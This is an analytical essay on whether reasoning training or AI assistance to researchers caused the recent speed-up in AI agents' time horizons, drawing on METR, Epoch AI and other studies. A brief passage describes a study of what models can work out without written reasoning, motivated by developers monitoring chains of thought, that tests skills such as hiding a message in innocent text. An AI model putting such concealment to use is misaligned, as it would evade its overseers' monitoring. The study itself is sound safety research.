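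In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) made the same calculation for separate steps. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and the agent never corrects an error, it has a 50% chance of completing $\ln 0.5/\ln p$ steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 138 at 99.5%. The extra half a percentage point doubles the length of the work, though the gain would hardly show on a benchmark of single steps.

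An agent that catches some of its mistakes has a lower effective failure rate. Suppose it makes one serious mistake per hour of human work, on average, and every mistake that it misses ruins the task:

| Mistakes it catches | 50% horizon | Success on a 5-minute task | Success on an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 min | 92% | 0.03% |
| Half | 1 h 23 min | 96% | 2% |
| 90% | 6 h 56 min | 99% | 45% |
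| 95% | 13 h 52 min | 99.6% | 67% |

Catching mistakes adds at most a few percentage points to the success rate on short tasks, but on an eight-hour task it turns near-certain failure into a good chance of success. Raising the share of mistakes caught from 90% to 95% doubles the horizon again, even though the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

Some direct evidence suggests that reasoning models recover better from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read the transcripts of 31 failed attempts by a GPT-4 version from November 2023 and 32 by o1. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in only 2. But o1 gave up too early in 16 cases, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison is rough because o1 solved more of the easy tasks, so its failures came from harder ones, and because the two models differ in more than their reasoning training.

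In a more controlled test, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to add that word's number to a running total. This requires no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. But by turn 15, even the best of them, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answered without writing out its reasoning, had got every turn right in fewer than half of its runs.

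The researchers then planted wrong totals in the earlier turns. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made, probably because language models tend to continue a text's existing pattern. Larger models had the same weakness, but the accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning models at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier total was wrong.

Reinforcement learning may have caused this by rewarding correct results over plausible continuations. But the reasoning models also started each turn without their earlier chains of thought and reasoned afresh. Deleting old turns from the history helped the ordinary models too, so some of the benefit may come from how the models manage their context.

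Models could do many more additions in a single turn when they wrote out their reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four without it, while R1, which DeepSeek built on the same pretrained model, managed over 100. GPT-5 did 2,176, with at least 80% of its totals correct, and the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, did 432. Adding numbers from a list is much simpler than fixing software, and Sinha and colleagues consider success at such addition necessary but not sufficient for long work. They also found that larger models lasted for more turns even without reasoning text. A falling failure rate could therefore come from older kinds of progress, such as making models larger, as well as from reasoning training.

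### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Ord's model assumes a constant failure rate, so an agent finishes a task of length $t$ with probability $2^{-t/H}$, where $H$ is its 50% horizon. Setting this probability to 0.8 gives $t = 0.322\,H$, so the 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured a ratio of about 5 in METR's data. Agents do worse on short tasks, and better on long ones, than a constant failure rate implies.

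Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after a reanalysis of METR's data with a more flexible curve:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/H)^{k}}$$

If $k$ is 1, this is the old model. If $k$ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that hasn't failed in the first hour is less likely to fail in the next. A value of 0.7 makes the 80% horizon 5 times shorter than the 50% horizon. The reanalysis put most AI agents at around 0.6 and people at 0.37, which would mean a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent does better on very long tasks. Newer agents had much lower failure rates overall, but $k$ had hardly changed.

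However, these curves can't show what happens inside a task. An agent could fail at a constant rate throughout each task, but with a half-life of 8 hours on easy tasks and 30 minutes on hard ones. If half the tasks of each length were easy, its 50% horizon would be 91 minutes and its 80% horizon would be 20 minutes, 4.5 times shorter. Its overall success rate would fall slowly at long lengths because it would fail most of the hard tasks but still pass many easy ones. Ord noted this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

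Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that whenever METR's fitted curve has an 80% horizon at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, constant failure rates that differ between tasks can produce the curve exactly. Failure rates that rise during a task can also produce it exactly.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these cases. If an agent nearly always gets the same result on a given task, most of the variation is between tasks, and its success on any one kind of task must drop more sharply with length than the combined curve does. In METR's data, all attempts agree for 83% of agent-task pairs, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each agent had the same chance of success on all tasks with the same difficulty rating. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate in any model. For all five leading models in METR's first data release, the repeated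 attempts suggested a rising rate.

In the newer data, the result depended on where METR's task lengths came from. When Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed people on, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. Even a clear rise could also occur because longer tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people. Testing that would require running agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

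Halving failure rates still lengthens horizons when the rate differs between tasks or changes within one. In the example with easy and hard tasks, halving both failure rates doubles the 50% horizon to 182 minutes and the 80% horizon to 40 minutes. If the rate really changes within a task, halving it multiplies both horizons by $2^{1/k}$, which is 2.7 when $k$ is 0.7 and 1.4 when $k$ is 2. In each case the two horizons grow by the same factor, which matches the nearly equal doubling times that Kwa and colleagues measured, 207 and 204 days.

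### New abilities or more reliable ones?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the best-known case that this training adds no new abilities. The paper compared pretrained models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The versions trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one collection of science and mathematics problems, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

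An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a pretrained model has a 5% chance of solving each of 80 problems in a set of 100, and no chance of solving the other 20. After training, it has a 60% chance of solving each of 70 of those 80 problems but can no longer solve the remaining 10. Its score with one attempt per problem rises from 4% to 42%, while its score with 128 attempts per problem, where one correct attempt is enough, falls from almost 80% to 70%.

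Lucky guesses could explain some of the mathematics problems that pretrained models solved only after many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions. Of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the pretrained model had solved, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. Pretrained models also solved more programming problems when given many attempts, and guessing rarely passes all the tests there. Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, let models solve problems they couldn't solve before.

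*OMEGA* (2025) found similar limits using mathematics problems that test skills separately and in combination. After reinforcement learning on two skills separately, models often solved more than 69% of the problems for each skill, but mostly failed when a problem required both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a new kind of strategy.

Cheng and colleagues found evidence on both sides. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, and in most of their tests it did better than the original model with one attempt but worse with 1,024. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, training raised success from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. The trained model used fewer strategies per problem, 2.7 on average instead of 3.2, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy found in none of the original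 model's sixteen answers to the same problem.

Neither result proves that the model learned something new. A strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time would be missing from a sample of sixteen answers 44% of the time. A higher score at 1,024 attempts can also come from making a very rare strategy more common. If the chance of success on each attempt rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to nearly 100%. Cheng and colleagues' own theory explains gains and losses this way, without any new strategies.

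Zhang and colleagues looked for the individual token choices that account for the gain. They had a small pretrained model write answers to 120 AIME problems and substituted the trained model's next token wherever the two models' choices differed. They replaced about 4% of tokens this way. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%, and the answers became almost twice as long. Making the pretrained model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, produced 35% of the gain on its own.

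The pretrained model could write 96% of the text and still get nearly the whole benefit, which suggests that most of the necessary skill was already there. Zhang and colleagues also tried a sampling method that favours answers the pretrained model is already likely to give. It brought no consistent gain on the AIME, so the remaining 4% wasn't simply the text the pretrained model was most likely to write. The combined model solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. So the training had made some solutions rarer, though the pretrained model could still reach them with a little guidance.

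The best argument that reinforcement learning creates abilities comes from tasks that chain many skills together. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training perfects simple steps, which lets the model complete long sequences that it almost never completed before. On a ten-step task, a model with 60% reliability per step finishes 0.6% of attempts, while one with 95% reliability finishes 60%. On a hundred-step task, going from 90% to 99% reliability per step raises the success rate from about 1 in 38,000 to more than 1 in 3. Even if the model arguably had the ability all along, it succeeded too rarely for anyone to use it, and a thousand attempts would probably not have revealed it.

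A model that can do each step reliably may still fail at longer work if it has never learned to combine the steps. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's skill to problems with three to five parts when its earlier training had included worked examples with two parts. Without those examples, the model didn't improve, even though it could do each part separately. *Select and Improve* notes that this result conflicts with another study, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had.

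The two sides disagree less about the time horizon than they seem to. A longer horizon mostly requires reliability over many steps, and neither side denies that reinforcement learning improves reliability. Their views differ more in what they imply about the future. The experiments comparing many attempts used open models with roughly 3 to 32 billion parameters and much less training than the leading labs use. Yue and colleagues themselves thought that longer training, and practice in which a model acts and receives the results, might produce new abilities.

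If the training only makes existing abilities reliable, the pretrained model limits how much it can help. Gains slow down as the success rate with one attempt approaches the pretrained model's success rate with hundreds of attempts, and after that labs need better pretraining or a stronger teacher. Models had not come close to that limit in 2025, when Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms and found that single-attempt success after training was still far below the pretrained models' success with 256 attempts.

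If the training builds new abilities out of old ones, the model can learn from progressively harder problems. When a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of groups of sixteen attempts contain a success, so it learns almost nothing from that problem. Once better basic skills raise the chance to 1 in 20, 56% of groups contain a success and the model can start to learn from it. Gains could then continue for as long as labs can supply harder problems with checkable answers, which is expensive when a single attempt takes hours.

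## Does the speed-up appear when and where reasoning training would predict?

The speed-up mostly appears when and where reasoning training would predict, though some of the tests are weak. Progress sped up within a few months of the first reasoning models, and it has been much slower when models have to answer without writing out their reasoning. If reasoning training is the cause, progress should also have sped up most on work whose results a program can check. We can't really tell whether it did, because nearly all the measurements that go back before 2024 are of checkable work.

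### The months before o1

OpenAI released o1-preview in mid-September 2024. If reasoning models caused the speed-up, the trend should have bent then or a little later. But Epoch AI's best estimate for the bend in the ECI was 8 April, five months before that release, so perhaps something else changed in early 2024. Models that answered without long reasoning were also improving quickly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set an ECI record in June 2024, and it and its October update kept up well with o1 on software work. The best score of any non-reasoning model rose by about 11 points in the year to February 2025, not far below the 14 points a year that reasoning models have gained since.

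The fitted date is uncertain, but that alone doesn't answer the objection, because Epoch's 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024 and ends just before o1-preview came out. On METR's first task suite, the same method put the bend in October 2024, a month after o1-preview. That date is uncertain too. In its note on modelling assumptions, METR explains that the mix of task types at a given length strongly affects a horizon estimate, often by a factor of two in either direction, which equals one doubling, or several months of progress.

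The method also tends to date a jump too early, because its two segments have to meet and so can't represent one. Epoch's separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models have such a jump between them. Extended backwards, those lines cross in February 2024, before anyone had released a reasoning model.

To estimate the size of this error, suppose the best score followed the slower line until mid-September 2024, then jumped to the faster one and stayed on it. Suppose also that the record-setting models were spread evenly from December 2021 to December 2025. The bent line with the smallest squared error then bends in late May 2024, about three and a half months before the jump. Epoch's date of 8 April is seven weeks earlier still, a difference well within the noise. The calculation assumes the jump, so it can't show that reasoning models caused the speed-up, but if they did, we would expect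 a fitted date roughly in the spring of 2024.

The raw scores also suggest September, since the best ECI score jumped by almost 13 points in the half-year when o1-preview and o1 came out.

Models that improved quickly without long reasoning are harder to explain. Their developers may already have used reinforcement learning on checkable tasks without saying so. Some people suspected this of Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was unusually good at programming for its time. DeepSeek's researchers had also published GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, early in 2024. Labs could also have trained ordinary models on solutions written by reasoning models, which might explain some of the gains made after September but not those before.

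Outsiders can't check either suggestion, because labs seldom publish such details. Anyone who accepts hidden reinforcement learning too readily can use it to explain away every early improvement. Hidden reinforcement learning would also change the explanation slightly, because if it helped models that wrote little before answering, the first gains came without much extra inference compute. More ordinary improvements, such as cleaner data or more code in pretraining, could have had the same effect and would support neither explanation.

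An early speed-up doesn't support the AI-assistance explanation either. Models released in the spring of 2024 came out of research done largely in 2023, when the best assistant available to most researchers was GPT-4, which had a time horizon of about four minutes. GPT-4 would have had to make those researchers much faster to speed up the whole trend.

The pace after o1 gives another check on the timing. Labs greatly increased reinforcement learning in 2025, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, had thought that this might bring an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that horizons had doubled every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. By these figures most of the speed-up came after o1, as it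 should have if reasoning models were responsible. (METR's enlarged suite gives shorter doubling times for the same years.)

The large increase in reinforcement learning didn't bring a large jump. At the 2025 pace, an eight-hour horizon was still about eight months away when GPT-5 came out. Greenblatt estimated that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, which is a modest increase if the amount of reinforcement learning determined the pace.

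### Progress without written reasoning

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. To do more on a hard problem, it has to write intermediate steps and use them as input for the next ones. Reasoning training makes models much better at this. So if that training caused the speed-up, models that have to answer without writing intermediate steps should have kept improving at roughly their old pace.

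*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, Redwood Research, August 2026) contains a suitable test, though the researchers designed it for another purpose. Developers look for dangerous plans by reading a model's chain of thought, and they wanted to know how much a model could work out without one.

They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks. These covered mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, tool use, and safety-related skills such as hiding a message in innocent text. They used prompts and output format limits to stop the models from writing any reasoning before the answer. They then fitted logistic curves to the results, as Kwa and colleagues had done for METR.

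The researchers measured the difficulty of each question in two ways. The first was the time a person needs to solve it with pencil, paper and a calculator. They had these times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. The second was the amount of written reasoning the question requires. To measure this, they had OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini try each question eight times and took the fewest reasoning tokens in any successful attempt. They dropped questions that o3-mini never solved.

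| Measure of difficulty | GPT-5.5's 50% horizon | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solving time | about 3 minutes | 373 days | 167–691 days |
| Reasoning tokens o3-mini needs | about 1,500 tokens | 437 days | 341–571 days |

Ward and colleagues compared the 373-day doubling time with one of 182 days for METR's software tasks, on which models may reason in writing. (Kwa and colleagues themselves gave 207 days for those tasks.) Horizons have therefore roughly doubled each year without written reasoning and quadrupled with it. The trends diverge after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues conclude that most gains since then have come from written reasoning.

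On METR's tasks, the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview three years later, a factor of about 270. If it had doubled every 373 days, it would have grown by a factor of about 8 over the same period.

This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the reasoning-model explanation, but it is less decisive than it looks. The 95% interval based on human solving times, 167 to 691 days, includes 182 days, so the two trends could be equally fast by that measure. The interval based on reasoning tokens is narrower and lies entirely above 182 days. However, the researchers treated the token counts as exact, and a question that takes twice as many tokens doesn't necessarily take a person twice as long.

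The slower pace stayed near one doubling a year when the researchers left out any single model, kept only questions with measured human times, or added questions that call for longer answers or several rounds of tool use. Across individual subjects, the doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days, well above 182 days in every case.

The two trends are also hard to compare because they come from different tasks. METR's agents run commands, see what happens and correct their work, while Ward and colleagues' main estimate comes from questions with short answers. Some of those questions test factual recall, so part of that trend reflects what models know rather than how well they reason. Giving the same models the same questions with and without reasoning would be a cleaner comparison.

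The ban on reasoning may also lower the scores of new models more than those of old ones. Ward and colleagues point out that a forced short answer is unusual for a reasoning model and could hurt its performance. GPT-2 had no reasoning training, so the ban didn't affect it in this way. If this effect makes the recent horizons too low, the true trend without reasoning is faster than 373 days, and the gap between the trends is smaller.

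The gap also opened rather early. GPT-4 came out 18 months before o1-preview, and the ordinary models of that period could already write out steps while working on METR's tasks. Some of the gap therefore comes from written reasoning that large-scale reinforcement learning did not produce. The study gives good evidence that the gains came from what models write before they answer, but weaker evidence about the training that taught them to write it.

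Ward and colleagues report that the trend without reasoning has shown roughly one doubling a year since 2019. If AI assistance had made research much faster from 2024 on, these doublings should have started to come more often too. Researchers with AI help should find better ways to filter data, design networks and run pretraining, all of which make a model better at answering straight away.

With 14 models over seven years, though, only a large change would be visible. If this kind of progress had become 50% faster in April 2024, the horizon would have doubled 2.9 times in two years instead of twice, making it only about twice as long as on the old trend. Horizons for single models are too uncertain for that difference to be noticeable. If progress had become three times as fast, the horizon would be about fifteen times as long, and the researchers would almost certainly have noticed. So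 the steady trend is evidence against a very large general effect of AI assistance, but it is compatible with a moderate one.

Labs could also have used AI to speed up research on reasoning alone. After o1, they had good reason to move people, chips and AI tools into reinforcement learning. Much of that work is writing checkable tasks and the programs that mark them, the sort of coding that AI does well. AI assistance would then make reasoning models improve faster without changing the trend for models without reasoning. AI could even have helped with pretraining while that trend stayed steady. If labs moved researchers away from pretraining and it still progressed at the old pace, something must have made up for the loss, possibly AI.

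I find this only partly convincing as an alternative. Pretraining research also depends on code and experiments, so the same tools should have helped there too.

If a steady trend is 90% likely under the reasoning-model explanation and 50% likely under the AI-assistance explanation, observing one multiplies the odds of the first over the second by 1.8. That favors the reasoning-model explanation, but not strongly enough to settle the question.

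### Work that a program can check

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks suits programming and mathematics much better than work where success is vague or takes months to show, such as choosing a research direction. So if this training caused the speed-up, progress should have sped up most in programming and mathematics.

The three measures that sped up in Epoch AI's curve comparison lean towards those two fields. But WeirdML, where a single straight line fitted best, is also a programming benchmark. Models write machine-learning code, and a program measures how accurately that code classifies the test data, so the results are as easy to check as those of the measures that sped up.

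Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's unusual working conditions may be the reason. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If that is right, the speed-up appears where labs have actually trained their models, not on every task that a program could mark.

Progress on WeirdML may also have sped up, with too few data to show it. Epoch has only about a year of results from before the first reasoning models. If scores on a scale like the ECI's rose by 7 points a year for one year, and then by 14 points a year for a year and a half, a single straight line would typically miss them by only about 1.2 points, which is less than the uncertainty in many models' scores. A straight line indicates a constant pace, which could still be fast.

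METR found that time horizons are about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. For making coffee in the real world, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon was about two minutes. If horizons for screen-based work also double every 131 days, they are roughly two years behind those for software.

METR attributes that gap largely to poor perception, so it may not support the reasoning-model explanation. A program can often check screen-based work, for instance by looking for the right file in the right folder. The comparison also concerns how good models are, whereas the prediction concerns how fast they improve, and a field that is two years behind can advance just as quickly. Even within software, the human effort a job requires isn't always a good guide to its difficulty for AI. METR notes that on SWE-Lancer,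 OpenAI's benchmark of paid software jobs, a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate.

METR's update of November 2026 is more relevant because it includes open-ended work that can't be graded automatically. The fast trend continued on tasks that can be. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

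Models did much worse on the tasks that need judgement. Kinniment and colleagues had them design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Yet models seem to be improving at this work as well. METR rated performance on evaluation design "clearly below the bar" a year before Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". Two verbal grades can't be converted into a doubling time. Faisal adds that there are few judgement tasks and that most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. A comparison that goes back only one year also can't show whether progress sped up in 2024.

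Models show a similar weakness on the labs' own work. OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) two days before METR's update, and Newsroom America reports that the company's models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate that the 80% horizon on real work was about 16 minutes for OpenAI's models and 9 minutes for Google's. When he converted the models' ECI scores to METR's scale, he got nearly 9 hours and just over 6 hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would suggest.

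Differences in whose working time was measured may account for much of that gap. If the labs' figures are based on staff who know the code and work 5 to 18 times faster than newcomers, as the maintainers did in METR's small comparison, a 33-fold gap shrinks to about 2-fold to 7-fold. Employees may also hand over harder work as models improve, which would hold down the internal horizon. Real work also differs from benchmarks in other ways, such as vaguer instructions and unwritten background knowledge.

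METR points out that benchmark makers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Progress on benchmarks therefore tends to look faster than progress on work in general, whatever the training method.

| Work | Can a program check it? | How good are models? | Did progress speed up in 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | Yes | Tasks of about a working week | Yes |
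| Mathematics | Mostly | Horizons similar to software | Yes |
| WeirdML | Yes | Steady improvement | No sign of it, but a weak test |
| Operating a computer by sight | Often | Horizons 40–100 times shorter than software | Unknown |
| Designing AI evaluations | No | None useful to METR | Unknown |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | No | Worse than people | Unknown |

The last column has no answers for work that a program can't check, so we can't compare progress there with the faster progress in software and mathematics. Even a clear difference wouldn't fully separate the two explanations. Labs that use AI to speed up their research would still direct much of it at programming and mathematics, because they can measure progress there and because AI that programs better helps their own staff.

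The prediction about written reasoning held best, since progress without it has stayed near one doubling a year. The timing prediction held within the error of the fitted dates, if one allows for the jump that came with o1. Models are better at checkable work, as the reasoning-model explanation implies, but it is still unclear whether progress also sped up more on that work than on the rest.

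## Was AI's help to researchers large enough in 2024 and 2025 to cause the speed-up?

AI's help was probably too small to cause the speed-up. Technical workers in a METR survey recalled that AI had made their work about 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. On ordinary assumptions, a gain of that size makes overall AI progress about 7% faster, but progress sped up by 40% to 90%. To cause a speed-up that large, AI would have had to make each researcher three to eight times as productive, and all measurements from 2024 and 2025 are far below that. However, AI may have helped in ways that studies of coding don't measure, and by the end of 2025 its contribution was no longer negligible.

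### From uplift to overall progress

Suppose a lab triples its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms every year, where algorithms include data and training methods. Its effective compute then grows ninefold a year, and half of the progress comes from algorithms. AI help for researchers speeds up only the algorithmic half, since it doesn't give the lab more chips.

Algorithms improve when researchers have ideas and test them, so the pace $g$ of algorithmic progress depends on both people and chips. A simple formula for this is

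$$g \propto L^{a}\,K^{1-a}$$

$L$ is research labour, the amount of work researchers get done, including any help from AI. $K$ is experiment compute, the chips a lab uses to test ideas. The number $a$, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters. If $a$ is 0.5, doubling labour alone makes algorithmic progress 1.41 times as fast, and doubling labour and experiment compute together makes it twice as fast.

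An uplift of $U$ multiplies labour by $U$. If a share $s$ of progress came from algorithms before AI began to help, overall progress speeds up by a factor of

$$S = (1-s) + s\,U^{a}$$

With an uplift of 1.3 and $s$ and $a$ both at 0.5, algorithmic progress runs $1.3^{0.5}$, or 1.14, times as fast, and overall progress 1.07 times as fast. The lab in the example would improve its algorithms 3.5-fold a year instead of threefold, and its effective compute would grow 10.5-fold instead of ninefold. If ECI scores rise by a fixed amount with each doubling of effective compute, their trend line also gets 7% steeper.

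The measured speed-up was a factor of 1.4 on METR's first task suite and 1.85 on the ECI. An uplift of 1.3 would explain between a twelfth and a sixth of the extra pace.

We can also work backwards from the speed-up. For overall progress to run 1.85 times as fast, algorithmic progress has to run 2.7 times as fast, because the half that comes from training compute hasn't changed. The lab in the example would have to improve its algorithms about 19-fold every year. That would require multiplying labour by 2.7 squared, an uplift of 7.3. A speed-up of 1.4 would require an uplift of 3.2. Cotra (2026) did a similar calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and found that doubling overall progress would require an uplift of four to nine.

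### How much the assumptions matter

Economists call this formula a Cobb–Douglas production function. It is popular because it needs only one number, $a$, and because extra labour has a diminishing effect when the supply of chips stays the same. But $a$ is mostly a guess. According to Kwa (2026), Ryan Greenblatt has suggested 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute.

One objection is that the formula puts no limit on what labour can achieve alone. With $a$ at 0.5, a lab with a million times the labour and no extra chips would make algorithmic progress a thousand times as fast, which is hard to believe if ideas need testing. The usual alternative is a function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). With equal weights it is

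$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ sets how easily labour can replace compute, and Cobb–Douglas is the case where $\rho$ approaches 0. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a $\rho$ of −0.2. At that value, more labour still speeds up progress, but the pace can never exceed 32 times its starting level.

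Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the labs shifted their spending heavily towards chips, which suggests that one can easily replace the other. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, and anything above 1 means that labour and compute are substitutes.

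But the largest models also grew, so an experiment near the size of those models became more expensive even as computation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computation, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments. Their results are far from settling the question, because they had only 27 data points and assumed, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every lab always spent a third as much computation on research as on training.

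The uplift needed to explain the measured speed-up varies a lot with these choices:

| Share of progress from algorithms | How labour and compute combine | Uplift needed for 1.4 | Uplift needed for 1.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Cobb–Douglas, $a$ = 0.5 | 3.2 | 7.3 |
| Half | Cobb–Douglas, $a$ = 0.55 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Half | CES, $\rho$ = −0.2 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Half | CES, elasticity 2.58 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
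| Half | CES, elasticity 0 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Two thirds | Cobb–Douglas, $a$ = 0.5 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| All | Cobb–Douglas, $a$ = 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Half | Only labour matters | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| All | Only labour matters | 1.4 | 1.85 |

An uplift of 1.3 comes close only in the last row, where neither training compute nor experiment compute contributes anything to progress. Nobody is likely to defend that assumption, given that the labs spend tens of billions of dollars on chips. The choice of function hardly changes the effect of a small uplift. In the first four rows, an uplift of 1.3 makes algorithmic progress between 1.14 and 1.16 times as fast.

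The required uplift also grows with time. In the fuller equation that Whitfill and Wu use, algorithmic efficiency $A$ improves at the rate

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F^{\lambda}$$

where $F$ is the combined research input and $\theta$ is a constant. If $\phi$ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more research than the last, because researchers have already used the easier ideas. A one-off uplift then brings a burst of faster progress that gradually fades, and a lasting speed-up requires an uplift that keeps growing. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate or get in the way of each other's work, so that doubling all the inputs less than doubles the pace.

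These details can change a forecast by years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario, accounts for experiment compute and the growing difficulty of finding ideas, both of which their earlier model left out. Including experiment compute delayed by about a year the predicted date for an AI that can do all of a lab's coding. Accounting for ideas becoming harder to find, together with lower estimates of how much early AI systems help, delayed it by about two more years.

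### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

The most carefully controlled evidence from this period concerns experienced programmers, not AI researchers. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the developers defined the tasks in advance, AI couldn't make them look more productive just by producing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces.

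Between February and June 2025, the developers finished 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was available, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models for programming. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. Screen recordings showed that when the developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.

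The trial doesn't show that AI slowed AI research in early 2025. The projects in the trial had more than a million lines of code on average and strict standards, and AI slowed the developers most on the tasks they knew best. An AI researcher writing a short script to test an idea is much better placed to benefit from AI. Becker and colleagues thought that small new projects, or work on unfamiliar code, could see large gains.

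Earlier experiments did find gains. Becker and colleagues cite two trials on set exercises, with speed-ups of 21% and 56%, and several studies of real work in which output rose by 14% to 51%. The studies of real work counted lines of code, commits or proposed changes, which AI can increase without more getting done. Even a 51% increase doesn't imply much uplift for a researcher. Someone who spends half their time coding and produces 51% more code has an uplift of the square root of 1.51, or 1.23, by the same kind of formula as before.

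### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. An 18% saving means working 1.22 times as fast. For the new developers, the saving was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

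METR doesn't trust these numbers and thinks the true benefit was probably larger. By then many developers refused to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made taking part less attractive. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

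The missing tasks could have a considerable effect. If developers held back 30% of their work, measured by how long it would take unaided, and AI made them four times as fast on that part while saving 18% of the time on the rest, they would work 1.54 times as fast overall. That is less than half of the 3.2 times needed for the smaller of the two measured speed-ups, and it applies only to coding.

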